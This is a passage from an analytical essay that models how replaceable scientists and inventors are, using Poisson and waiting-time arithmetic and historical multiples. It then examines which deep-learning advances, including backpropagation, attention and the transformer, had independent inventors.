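Newer data have the same excess. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared a Poisson distribution and a power law on four sets of multiples: Merton's 264, a list of 1,434 by Simonton, 880 from the protein archive, and 624 breakthroughs from a database of scientific papers. The multiples followed the power law, in which the number of cases falls slowly as the number of discoverers rises, so discoveries with six or eight discoverers are uncommon but not extremely rare.

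Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are multiple rather than singular, and see their results as support for Merton. That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of multiple discovery. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new papers and stopped citing the old one, and they treat such papers as functionally equivalent. But a better microscope and a better dye might both displace an old method of looking at cells without being the same discovery. If the dye's inventor had given up, the microscope could have replaced the dye for only some purposes.

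The long tail itself is more useful, because we should expect one if μ differs a lot from one idea to another. Price gave every apple the same chance of being picked, but real researchers can see which ideas look promising, and more of them work on those. A long tail could also arise if early work on an idea attracts more people to it, and we can't separate the two explanations using the counts alone.

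Suppose there are 1,000 findable ideas. A hundred of them are popular, with μ = 3, and the other 900 are neglected, with μ = 0.2. The Poisson formula then gives these results:

| | 100 popular ideas | 900 neglected ideas | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds it | 5 | 737 | 742 |
| One discoverer | 15 | 147 | 162 |
| Two or more | 80 | 16 | 96 |

Of the 258 ideas that somebody finds, 96 (37%) are multiples, almost exactly Potter's rate. But nobody finds 74% of the ideas in this invented world, compared with 41% when every idea had the same μ. Most of the multiples come from the hundred popular ideas, only five of which go unfound. Someone who concluded from these multiples that science can spare any one discoverer would be right about the popular ideas but badly wrong about the neglected ones.

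The numbers are made up, but the pattern fits Clancy's evidence that important problems attract more rivals. It also means the two main errors in the four-in-ten estimate have opposite effects. Communication hides backups, which makes the estimate too high, while differences between ideas make it too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

*Scientific Creativity* (2021), a later paper by Simonton, bears on which ideas have a low μ. It scores the creativity of an idea as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is the initial chance that the idea comes to the scientist's mind, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the scientist knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. A routine solution that any trained person would think of and know to be right scores zero, however useful it is. The highest scores go to useful ideas that were unlikely to occur to the scientist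 and whose usefulness the scientist did not know beforehand.

Simonton's formula describes one person's thinking. If an idea that is unlikely to occur to one person is also unlikely to occur to everyone else, which seems a reasonable guess, few people will try it and μ will be low. The most original discoveries are then probably the least likely to be made by someone else if the first discoverer misses them. The exception is when the question is original but the answer follows easily once somebody has asked it, as it did for Simon's lunch guests.

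### What it takes to replace a genius

So far we have assumed that every researcher has the same small chance of success, which is obviously false. Merton's idea that one genius is worth a considerable array of lesser scientists allows for differences between researchers. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he used it to reconcile the theory that great scientists make all the basic advances with the theory that we could have done without those scientists.

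According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and several other people made them again. Two of them are now known as Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

Cavendish's case also shows that someone can make a discovery without science benefiting. Merton observed that new findings often go unnoticed, and that a second or third discoverer improves the odds that people hear about them. This is another reason to worry about singletons. In the Poisson model, an idea with one discoverer counts as found, but if that person is as secretive as Cavendish or as obscure as Mendel, science may for the time being gain no more from it than from a nullton.

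Merton gave no figure for how many scientists a genius is worth. His evidence was that great scientists had taken part in a great many multiples, which shows that other scientists could match them on individual discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 ordinary scientists are working on a problem, each with a 2% chance of solving it within ten years, and that they are joined by a genius worth another 40 of them. The chance that somebody solves it in that time is 80%. If one ordinary scientist leaves, the chance still rounds to 80%, but if the genius leaves instead, it drops to 55%.

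With 400 ordinary scientists on the problem, the genius would hardly matter, because the others would almost certainly solve it anyway. So how replaceable a scientist is depends as much on how many others are working on the problem as on the scientist's ability. Replacing the genius in the smaller field would mean finding another 40 competent people and persuading them to leave their current work. If they had been working on neglected ideas, some of those ideas would then go undiscovered.

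The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory that does a large share of the work on a problem, even if nobody in it is a genius. Losing the laboratory would set the field back as much as losing one very gifted person with the same chance of success, unless its staff kept working on the problem elsewhere.

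## How long a delay follows when an inventor is removed

To judge whether a missing inventor or laboratory would have mattered, we need to know the *counterfactual delay*, which is how much later someone else would have made the discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton warns against cutting "duplicate" grants, which implies that the delay depends on how many others are working on the problem. He thought there must be a best amount of duplication, beyond which another team adds almost nothing, but admitted that he had barely stated the problem of finding it, let alone solved it. A simple model of waiting gives a partial answer.

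### The wait for whoever is left

Suppose *n* groups are working on a problem, each with the same discovery rate λ, which is roughly its chance per year of solving the problem if nobody has solved it yet. Their combined rate is nλ, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(nλ). Removing *k* of the groups raises the average wait to 1/((n − k)λ), and the counterfactual delay is the difference between the two waits.

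With five groups and a rate of 0.1 a year each, which are purely illustrative numbers, the results are:

| Groups at work | Total rate per year | Average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.5 | 2 years | none |
| One missing | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Three missing | 0.2 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Three missing, but 70% of their effort moves to the other two | 0.41 | 2.4 years | 0.4 years |

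The last row shows how much the wait depends on what the missing groups' staff would have done instead. It assumes that staff who move are as productive as before. If they are only half as productive, the wait is 3.3 years.

Each further loss adds a longer delay than the one before. Going from five groups to four adds half a year, while going from two to one adds five years. The delays from losing each group alone therefore can't be added to find the delay from losing several. In this example, losing three of the five groups adds three years rather than a year and a half, because each was a backup for the other two.

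The model also gives a rough answer to Merton's question about duplication. One group has a 39% chance of solving the problem within five years, two groups have 63%, and five have 92%. A sixth would raise the chance only to 95%, so a funder who wants a quick solution might pay for only five groups.

Real groups differ in size and ability, so it is easier to work with shares of the total rate. Losing a group with a tenth of the total makes the wait 11% longer, and losing one with half doubles it. The delay this adds depends on the original wait. Doubling adds two months in a crowded field where somebody would succeed within two months, but it might add twenty years in a neglected field.

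Adding up rates like this makes sense only if the groups are trying somewhat different things. If all five have the same plan, they will all fail if it is bad, so the fifth group adds little as a backup.

### Removing the group that came first

The half-year in the table is the delay from removing a group before anyone knows who will succeed. People who ask about the telephone without Bell already know that Bell got the patent, so they are removing the group that succeeded first. In this model, the other four groups' earlier work brings them no closer to success, so it takes another 2.5 years on average for one of them to succeed.

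The two figures are consistent because each group comes first only a fifth of the time. A laboratory that came first on two of ten such discoveries saved the field 2.5 years on each of those two and nothing on the other eight, an average of half a year per discovery.

In reality, rivals make progress before they succeed, so a team with a nearly finished machine would need much less than 2.5 years. Gray, who had put the telephone aside, might have needed much more.

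### From one discovery to a whole technology

Most technologies depend on many discoveries, and the delays to each don't always add up. They do when nobody can start on one discovery until the one before it is complete. If a technology needs ten such discoveries and each takes half a year longer than it otherwise would, the technology comes five years late.

Usually, though, people can work on several steps at the same time. If eight of the ten discoveries would be ready early anyway, only the other two are *binding*, meaning that a delay to them delays the whole technology. In that case, the technology comes one year late. A delay at a binding step moves the final date by the same amount, however minor the discovery looks, while a delay at any other step matters only if it exceeds the spare time.

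It can be hard to tell beforehand which steps will hold up a technology. Suppose a technology needs ten steps that can all start at once, with five groups working on each, and each group succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year. The technology is complete when the last step is finished, which takes 5.9 years on average. With four groups on each step it takes 7.3 years, so removing one group from every step causes a delay of about a year and a half.

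The date of an advance may also depend on something other than ideas, such as computer speed. Suppose a laboratory has an idea in 2015 that its rivals would have had in 2017, but nobody can use it until computers are fast enough. Removing the laboratory causes no delay if fast enough computers arrive in 2018, and a one-year delay if they arrive in 2016. This assumes the computers would have arrived on the same date without the laboratory, which may be false if people bought them because of the laboratory's results.

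### Estimating the rate from coincidences

Realistic discovery rates are harder to find. In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, Lipton and Regan (2011) tried to explain why pairs of mathematicians so often prove the same theorem at nearly the same time. A second proof counts as independent only if it comes before news of the first has spread. If everyone else has a combined discovery rate of R per year and the news takes *u* years to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is 1 − e^(−Ru).

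To estimate R, they looked at how long the problems behind five famous results had been open. The average was about 25 years, which makes R about 1/25 per year. If news of a proof takes a year to spread, then about 4% of prominent theorems should have a second independent proof. They were still puzzled, because such coincidences seemed more common than that.

Several readers replied that theorems get easier to prove as mathematicians develop better tools. One reader, the mathematician Tim Gowers, cited the Poincaré conjecture. Only one person solved it, but Gowers argued that earlier work by Hamilton had made the problem substantially easier.

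The prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are among large numbers, seems to fit this objection. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin both proved it in 1896, 37 years after Bernhard Riemann's paper on the subject. If proofs had arrived at a constant rate of one every 37 years, the chance of a second proof within a year of the first would have been less than 3%. More likely, the tools had only recently become good enough. Removing either man in 1896 might then have delayed the proof by a year or so, even though the problem had been open for decades.

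Clancy does a similar calculation in reverse, using how often researchers are beaten to a result to estimate how long an abandoned idea would stay missing. He assumes that a project takes a year and has a 2% to 3% chance of being beaten to publication in that time, in line with the surveys and the protein archive. If the researcher gives up and the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, 54% to 67% of such ideas will still be missing after twenty years. If the project takes two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the figure rises to between 74% and 82%.

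Important ideas attract more competitors, so Clancy also tries a 10% chance each year that someone else finds the missing idea. At that rate, only 12% of ideas are still missing after twenty years. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly secure but the branches and twigs are not. The 10% is assumed, not measured, and it still implies an average wait of about ten years. That may be short enough for someone asking whether an idea would ever have turned up, but it is a very long time in an argument about when AGI arrives. For the average wait to be one year, the chance that someone else finds the idea would have to be about 63% a year.

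Clancy points out two weaknesses in these projections, either of which could change the results a lot. One is that they assume the chance of someone else finding a missing idea stays the same every year. If that chance starts at 2% a year but doubles every five years as tools improve, only 20% of ideas are still missing after twenty years, instead of 67%. The chance could also fall if the field moves on and nobody returns to the old question.

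The other weakness is that the projections use the same yearly chance of discovery for every idea. Suppose instead that a tenth of ideas have a 20% chance each year and the rest have 0.6%, for an average of about 2.5%. After twenty years, 80% of all the ideas would still be missing, compared with 60% if they all had the average chance. Almost none of the missing ideas would be from the tenth with the higher chance.

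Rivals also can't be assumed to continue at the same rate after an inventor is removed. Some may have avoided the problem because they knew a strong team was working on it, and they might take it up if that team disappeared. Others may have joined only because of the team's early results.

### How long inventions waited

We can also estimate the rate from how soon an invention appeared after it became possible. If it appeared quickly, the people trying to make it probably had a high combined rate, and losing one of them would have caused little delay.

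In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, Brian Potter asked the language model Claude to estimate two dates for major inventions since 1800: when someone could first plausibly have made each one, and when making it would first have been straightforward. Claude gave dates for 166 of them. More than half appeared within ten years of the straightforward date, and 90% within fifty years. Counting from the plausible date, 64% appeared within fifty years, but 30 took more than a century and eight took more than a thousand years.

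The waits have shortened. All 60 of the inventions made after 1900 came within fifty years of the straightforward date, and 75% came within ten. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes Potter's results to mean that most inventions could not have come earlier, with a few exceptions.

These waits were measured with every inventor still working, so we need the formula to estimate the delay from removing one. If three-quarters of inventions arrive within ten years and the rate is constant, the average wait is about seven years. Losing a fifth of the effort would then add almost two years, and losing half would add another seven. So even with the short waits after 1900, losing a large contributor could still matter.

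That calculation depends on Claude's dates, which Potter calls an AI's best guess and says he wouldn't swear to. It is also easy to think an invention was possible earlier than it was. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that anyone who makes such a claim has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because even a minor one can hold up an invention. The length of the wait also depends on which version of an invention is counted. John Loud's ballpoint pen of 1888 could have come much earlier, but it worked poorly, and László Bíró's useful version of 1938 needed much better manufacturing. Potter's list also leaves out inventions that were possible by 1970 but had not yet been made, so it understates the typical wait.

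Long waits also have different causes. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts probably had to wait until more people wanted lifts, so having more or fewer inventors would not have changed its timing much. Potter suspects that the safety pin would have been useful much earlier but hadn't occurred to anyone. In a case like that, removing the one person who thinks of it could delay the invention by decades.

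### The gap between two discoverers

When an invention has two discoverers, the gap between them is a reasonable estimate of the delay that would have followed without the first, if the second would have finished on the same date anyway and their version was as good. Cases that meet both conditions are often hard to find, mostly because people stop working when they hear that someone else has succeeded.

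Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers The Discovered*, describes a case where news of a discovery didn't spread. In 1996 Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published a paper showing how a random investor could beat professional stock pickers. They then learned that other people had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, and according to Vohra none of them had realised their work wasn't original. That is roughly one discovery every two and a half years, so removing any one discoverer would have delayed the idea's next appearance by about that long. The case is hardly typical, since it drew attention because so many people had made the same discovery.

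Other researchers usually stop working on a problem once a solution is published, so the observed gaps between independent discoveries are much shorter than the delay that would follow if the first discoverer were removed. Suppose the true average wait for a second discoverer is 2.5 years, but everyone else hears of the first success and gives up six months after it. Only 18% of discoveries would then have a second discoverer, and the average gap between the two would be about three months. A historian who averaged those gaps would underestimate the delay by a factor of ten. This is a serious problem for any argument based on how close together famous multiples were.

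Removing an inventor who was slow to publish can cause little or no delay. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, notes that Newton developed his calculus several years before Leibniz, though Leibniz published first. Without Newton, mathematicians would have had a published calculus no later than they did. Darwin, too, had his theory several years before Wallace's paper, so removing Darwin might not have delayed the first announcement of natural selection by much. But Ione reports that some people doubt anyone would have taken Wallace seriously without Darwin's support, so acceptance of the theory could have been delayed much longer.

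The length of the gap also depends on which dates one compares. Charles Townes of Columbia University wrote down his first ideas for the laser in September 1957, according to Physics Today's *The birth of the laser*. Gordon Gould, also at Columbia, wrote his own design in a notebook two months later, according to a chronology from the American Institute of Physics. But Townes and Arthur Schawlow applied for a patent in August 1958, and Gould filed his claims eight months later, in April 1959. Neither gap measures how much later a working laser would have come without Townes. The Physics Today account treats the invention as a process that lasted until December 1960, and quotes the historian Hugh Aitken's view that patent law encourages people to see an invention as a single act.

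People may also see something important and do nothing about it. A. W. Goodspeed and W. J. Jennings made X-ray pictures six years before Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery and filed them away. William Crookes noticed that photographic plates fogged near his tubes, and sent his equipment back to the manufacturer as defective. Counting these as discoveries would overstate how many people could have replaced Röntgen, because the field needed someone to investigate the effect. To take invented numbers, if one scientist a year saw the effect and only one in twenty followed it up, the average wait for a useful discovery would be twenty years. Similarly, Ione writes that others had made observations like Fleming's fifty years before he discovered penicillin, and only his led to antibiotics.

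Discoveries made only months apart can also differ in quality. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell each found a fast way to approximate the shortest route through a set of points on a flat surface. Lipton and Regan say that Mitchell's method came a few months later and was more complex, and that Arora could extend his own method to spaces with more dimensions. Without Arora, mathematicians would still have had a solution for flat surfaces within months, but perhaps not the extension.

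Finally, a tiny gap between independent discoveries may only show that several people were reacting to the same earlier discovery. In the autumn of 1984, four groups sent the same new formula for telling knots apart to the same journal within a few days of one another. The editors were satisfied that the groups had worked independently, and published one paper under all six authors' names. Removing any one group would have caused almost no delay. But all four had been inspired by recent work by a mathematician named Jones. A reader of Lipton and Regan's post thinks that mathematicians could easily have found the formula in the 1960s. They didn't, so without Jones they might have gone on missing it for years.

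## Which deep-learning advances had more than one inventor

Deep learning, the part of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, has had independent inventions like that of the 1984 knot formula. People who think its progress was overdetermined tend to cite backpropagation, which several people worked out separately between 1970 and 1986. But famous cases like this have the same bias as Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue, so a fairer test starts from a list that somebody drew up for another purpose.

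### Ten changes to language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, wanted to know which changes had made language models cheaper to train between 2012 and 2023. For most changes, they swapped one component of a small model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. For a few others they used estimates from earlier work. They weren't looking for coincidences, so their choice of changes shouldn't favour them. Ten of the changes are:

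- *Subword tokens.* A language model reads text as a series of tokens. Splitting rare words into common fragments lets a limited vocabulary cover any text.
- *Adam.* This is a rule for adjusting the network's numbers during training. It gives each number its own step size, depending on how large its recent corrections were.
- *Cosine schedule.* The steps shrink over the course of training, following a cosine curve.
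- *Pre-norm.* Networks rescale the signals between layers so that they neither explode nor fade. Pre-norm does this before each layer's calculation instead of after it, which makes training more stable.
- *RMSNorm.* This is a cheaper way to rescale, which skips subtracting the average.
- *Rotary positions.* The model keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers that represent each token through an angle that depends on its position.
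- *SwiGLU.* Inside each layer, one set of signals controls how much of another set gets through.
- *Mixture of experts.* Part of the network consists of many smaller networks, and each token uses only a few of them, so a much larger model costs little more to run.
- *Chinchilla balance.* DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.
- *The transformer.* This is a design for the whole network, and it needs a longer explanation, which comes later.

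In the table, a second version counts as independent only if its makers seem not to have got the idea from the first. The savings are the factors by which Gundlach and colleagues estimate each change reduces training compute. The dates come from published papers, so the table leaves out any earlier discovery that a laboratory did not publish.

| Change | Saving | First version | Next independent version | Earlier sources | Substitute |
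|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× at 2023 scale | Google, June 2017 | None known | Attention (2014), residual networks (2015) | Convolutional translators |
| Chinchilla balance | 3.7× at 2023 scale | DeepMind, March 2022 | None known | OpenAI study (2020) | Larger models, less text |
| Mixture of experts | About 2× | Google, January 2017 (large sparse version) | None known | Work at MIT and Toronto (1991) | Ordinary model, more compute |
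| Pre-norm | 1.87× | Google, by 2018 | Unclear | Microsoft's image networks (2016) | Rescaling afterwards |
| Subword tokens | 1.68× | Google, 2012 | Edinburgh, August 2015 | Compression method (1994), for Edinburgh | Whole words or letters |
| Adam | 1.67× | Amsterdam and Toronto, December 2014 | None known | Optimisers from 2011 and 2012 | Simpler optimisers |
| Rotary positions | 1.44× | Zhuiyi (China), February 2021 | None known | Position methods from 2017 and 2018 | Other position methods |
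| SwiGLU | 1.17× | Google, February 2020 | None known | Facebook's gated units (2016) | GeLU, an older function |
| RMSNorm | 1.09× | Edinburgh, October 2019 | Google, a week later | Layer normalisation (2016) | Layer normalisation |
| Cosine schedule | Under 1.05× | Freiburg, August 2016 | None known | Older shrinking schedules | Straight-line decrease |

Only two of the ten advances have a fairly clear second inventor. Google engineers built subword tokens for Japanese and Korean voice search, and three years later researchers in Edinburgh adapted an old file-compression method to do the same job in translation. The other advance is RMSNorm. A week after the Edinburgh paper on RMSNorm appeared, Google published T5, a language model that rescales its signals in the same way, and Google must have trained it well before then. Pre-norm is a doubtful case. Several groups were using it by 2019,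 but they may all have got it from the same place, since Microsoft had already made the same change in image networks and Google's shared transformer code offered it early on.

Two or three in ten is a little below Potter's 38% for historic inventions and far above the few per cent that Clancy estimates for ordinary papers. Ten cases are too few for a more exact comparison. The true number of backup inventors is probably higher, because AI researchers post their papers and code online as soon as they finish, and rivals can adopt the published version instead of finishing their own.

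The result also depends on how finely one divides the inventions. SwiGLU combines Facebook's gating with a function called Swish, which Google researchers announced in October 2017 after an automated search. Two other groups had already published the same function, one in 2016 and one early in 2017. So three groups discovered an ingredient of SwiGLU, but as far as anyone knows, only one person thought of combining it with the gates.

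Most of the advances with only one inventor had a decent substitute, which for timing can be as good as a second inventor. Without Adam, researchers would have used a simpler rule and needed at most about two-thirds more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite work suggesting that with the right settings the increase would have been much smaller. Without SwiGLU, they would have needed about 17% more. The lack of any one of these small changes would have made little difference to the field.

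Dates alone can also make one team's work look independent of another's when it wasn't. The second list, from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), covers 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. This Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay. Training a model to predict several coming tokens at once appears twice, from Meta in April 2024 and from the Chinese company DeepSeek that December, but DeepSeek's engineers cited Meta's paper as their inspiration. The list also has two methods for calculating attention with less memory, from Google in December 2021 and from Stanford in May 2022. The Stanford researchers discussed the Google paper in their own, so the independence of that pair is uncertain too.

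### The coincidences people usually cite

*Backpropagation* is a method for working out how to adjust each number in a network. It goes backwards through the layers from the error in the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each number contributed to that error. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, but he was studying rounding errors and didn't apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and applied it to neural networks in a 1982 paper. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, as did David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in *Nature* in 1986.

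Backpropagation became popular only with the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The discovery would have come no later without them, since LeCun and Parker already had the method. It is harder to say when researchers would have started using it. Linnainmaa's procedure had been in print for well over a decade without affecting neural network research, so having several discoverers did not guarantee quick adoption.

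*Image networks on graphics chips* are a weaker case. A convolutional network detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and graphics chips suit it because they do many simple calculations at once. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, published fast versions of such networks in February 2011 and won a contest to recognise traffic signs that summer. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the much larger ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. The field quickly switched to their approach.

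The Toronto team cited Cireşan's work, so their network was not an independent discovery. Their contribution was to train a larger network on a harder, closely watched problem, the ImageNet competition. Cireşan's group had the technique but didn't enter. Without Krizhevsky, somebody else would probably have trained such a network within a couple of years, because the method was in print and the chips were cheap.

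The clearest case of simultaneous invention in deep learning is the *variational autoencoder*. It learns to compress an example, such as a picture, into a few partly random numbers and then rebuild the picture from them. After training, it can turn fresh random numbers into new pictures. The difficulty was sending corrections backwards through a random step during training. Two teams solved this the same way, by drawing the randomness separately and feeding it in as another input. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted theirs 27 days later. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling acknowledged that the DeepMind team had worked independently.

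*Attention* began as a fix for machine translation. In early 2014, neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and translated from that list, so they handled long sentences poorly. Attention lets the system refer back to the original sentence. For each word it writes, it scores every source word for relevance and averages the source words' representations, weighted by those scores. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Montreal, published it with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio on 1 September 2014.

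Cho says in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* that Bahdanau arrived one morning with the idea for attention and explained it step by step on paper. Cho sensed immediately that it would work. In an account the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024, Bahdanau recalled that he had first planned a clumsier scheme, with cursors moving through the two sentences. He then thought of letting the network learn where to look, partly because he remembered his translation exercises at school. He considered the idea almost obvious and thought slow chips had been the main obstacle. He also pointed to two similar papers from October 2014, DeepMind's Neural Turing Machines and Facebook's Memory Networks.

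The dates support Bahdanau's view that attention was an obvious idea, though ideas often seem obvious to people who have already had them. DeepMind's "Neural Turing Machines" used a similar weighted lookup, but to read from a memory rather than to translate. Its lead author, Alex Graves, had used a more limited form of attention for handwriting in 2013. Facebook's "Memory Networks" also scored its memories for relevance, but it picked the best match instead of taking an average. If Bahdanau had spent his internship on something else, someone would probably have added attention to machine translation within a year.

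*Highway and residual networks* solved the problem that very deep networks trained worse than shallower ones. Both add a shortcut that carries a layer's input around the layer, so that the layer only has to learn a correction. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015, with adjustable gates on the shortcuts. That December, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, which have no gates. A residual network with 152 layers had already won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The Microsoft team called highway networks concurrent work. Seven months is long enough to read a paper and respond to it, so residual networks may be an independent invention or a simplification of highway networks.

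*Speculative decoding* makes a trained language model faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, using a rule that keeps the probability of each possible output exactly the same as without the draft. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google published it on 30 November 2022. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind followed 64 days later and said they had worked independently. But Google's parent company owned DeepMind, and both teams could read a 2018 Google paper on drafting several words at a time. If Google had never worked on language models, the field might have had neither version.

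The disputed case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, while the second learns to tell them apart. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal published it in June 2014. Schmidhuber argues that GANs are a special case of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, where one network earns a reward for actions whose results another network fails to predict. He also considers them closely related to his 1991 method of predictability minimisation, where one network learns to predict another's internal signals while the other learns to make them unpredictable.

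In their own paper, Goodfellow and colleagues answered the second claim. They wrote that predictability minimisation uses competition only to assist another training goal, whereas competition is a GAN's only goal. The kind of competition also differs, because in a GAN one network produces a whole image for the other to judge.

Schmidhuber was clearly first to train two networks with opposed aims. But nobody before Goodfellow seems to have had a working network that learned to make realistic pictures by fooling a detector, which is what people who later built image generators needed. Olli Niemitalo, a Finnish blogger, sketched something close in 2010 but never built it. Under this narrower definition, the GAN was invented only once. It has mattered less than people expected in 2014, because diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, have replaced it for most image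 generation.

Four of these seven cases are fairly clear multiples: backpropagation, variational autoencoders, attention and speculative decoding. Someone who started from the famous examples would therefore estimate the rate at over half, compared with two or three in ten on the list compiled for another purpose.

### The transformer

Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. As *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains, an LSTM has gates that control what it uses, what it writes to its memory and what it forgets. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time.

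A transformer handles all the tokens of a training text together. For each token it calculates a query (what the token is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the information it passes on). It compares every query with every key and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. This is called self-attention because the tokens of a text attend to one another. It consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very well.

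In June 2017, eight people at Google published the transformer, a network built more or less entirely from attention. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, points out that attention predated it. So did self-attention, which researchers in Edinburgh had put inside an LSTM in January 2016. In June 2016, a Google team used attention without any LSTM to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit was on both Google teams. Schmidhuber also claims an ancestor, a 1991 network that he and colleagues later showed to be mathematically equivalent to a simplified kind of transformer.

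So several people had the parts of the transformer, and one team put them together. The closest to a second inventor was a team at Facebook. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) published a rival translation model in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* about five weeks before the transformer. They also wanted a network that could process a whole sentence at once during training, but they used convolutions. Each layer processes a small window of neighbouring words, and stacking layers widens the range covered, so six layers with five-word windows cover 25 words.

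Facebook's translator beat a deep LSTM from Google by 0.5 BLEU points on English to German and 1.6 on English to French. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Facebook's system was also about ten times as fast.

The smaller of Google's two transformers scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 25.2 for the Facebook network, and by Google's estimate it needed about a third of the training compute. The Facebook network would still have been a good substitute for translating sentences in 2017. It would have worked less well on long documents, because each extra layer extends its range by only four words. Connecting words a thousand apart therefore takes about 250 layers, unless the windows are much larger, while a transformer can do it in one.

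But Facebook's researchers had little left to change. Their network already worked without recurrence (the LSTM's step-by-step reading). It had shortcuts around its layers and numbers marking each word's position, and every layer of the half that writes the translation used attention to look at the source sentence. To get something close to a transformer, they would have had to drop the convolutions and let the words of a sentence attend to one another. That may have looked like a bigger step then than it does now, but with one group that close, the field probably wouldn't have waited long for it.

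A design that did nearly as well as the transformer in 2017 might have fallen far behind at today's scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including transformers and convolutional networks, and found that the best one can change with model size.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the transformer has a real substitute. They trained 672 models with up to seven billion parameters, some transformers and some xLSTMs, a modern relative of the LSTM. At every level of compute they tested, the xLSTM made better predictions. Its way of combining information across a text takes less compute than attention, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model.

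This suggests that attention isn't the only way to build a large language model. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the transformer. Beck and colleagues, who include the xLSTM's own developers, among them LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, compared it with a transformer design from 2023. The xLSTM also borrows a good deal from the transformer. It can train on all the tokens of a text in parallel, and it alternates layers that mix information between tokens with layers that process each token separately, as a transformer does. Researchers who had never seen a transformer might have developed a similar design, but probably not by 2018.

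### How much of the efficiency came from one idea

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is never completely predictable. Above that floor, the loss follows a power law:

loss above the floor = A × C^(−α)

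C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that depend on the design. They measured α as 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the transformer's remaining loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. The transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's budget, so it nearly doubles each time that budget goes up tenfold.

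At the smallest scale compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017 raises this to about 77 times. At the scale of 2023, the LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute as even an early transformer without the later improvements. The changes that could be accounted for together give a gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The transformer makes up 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where two improvements of ten times count the same as one of a hundred. The Chinchilla balance adds 16%. Mixture of experts and all the small changes together make up the remaining 12%, a factor of 2.6.

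The small changes also produce a smaller combined gain than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separately measured gains of all the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer gives a predicted gain of 21.7 times at small scale, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

The 2017 figure roughly agrees with other estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a transformer that matched a 2014 translator with 61 times less compute, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the gain at more than 50 times. The 2023 figure is much less certain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so it relies on extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. If the true difference between the two values of α is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere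 from 485 to 35,860 times, although the transformer and the Chinchilla balance still account for most of it.

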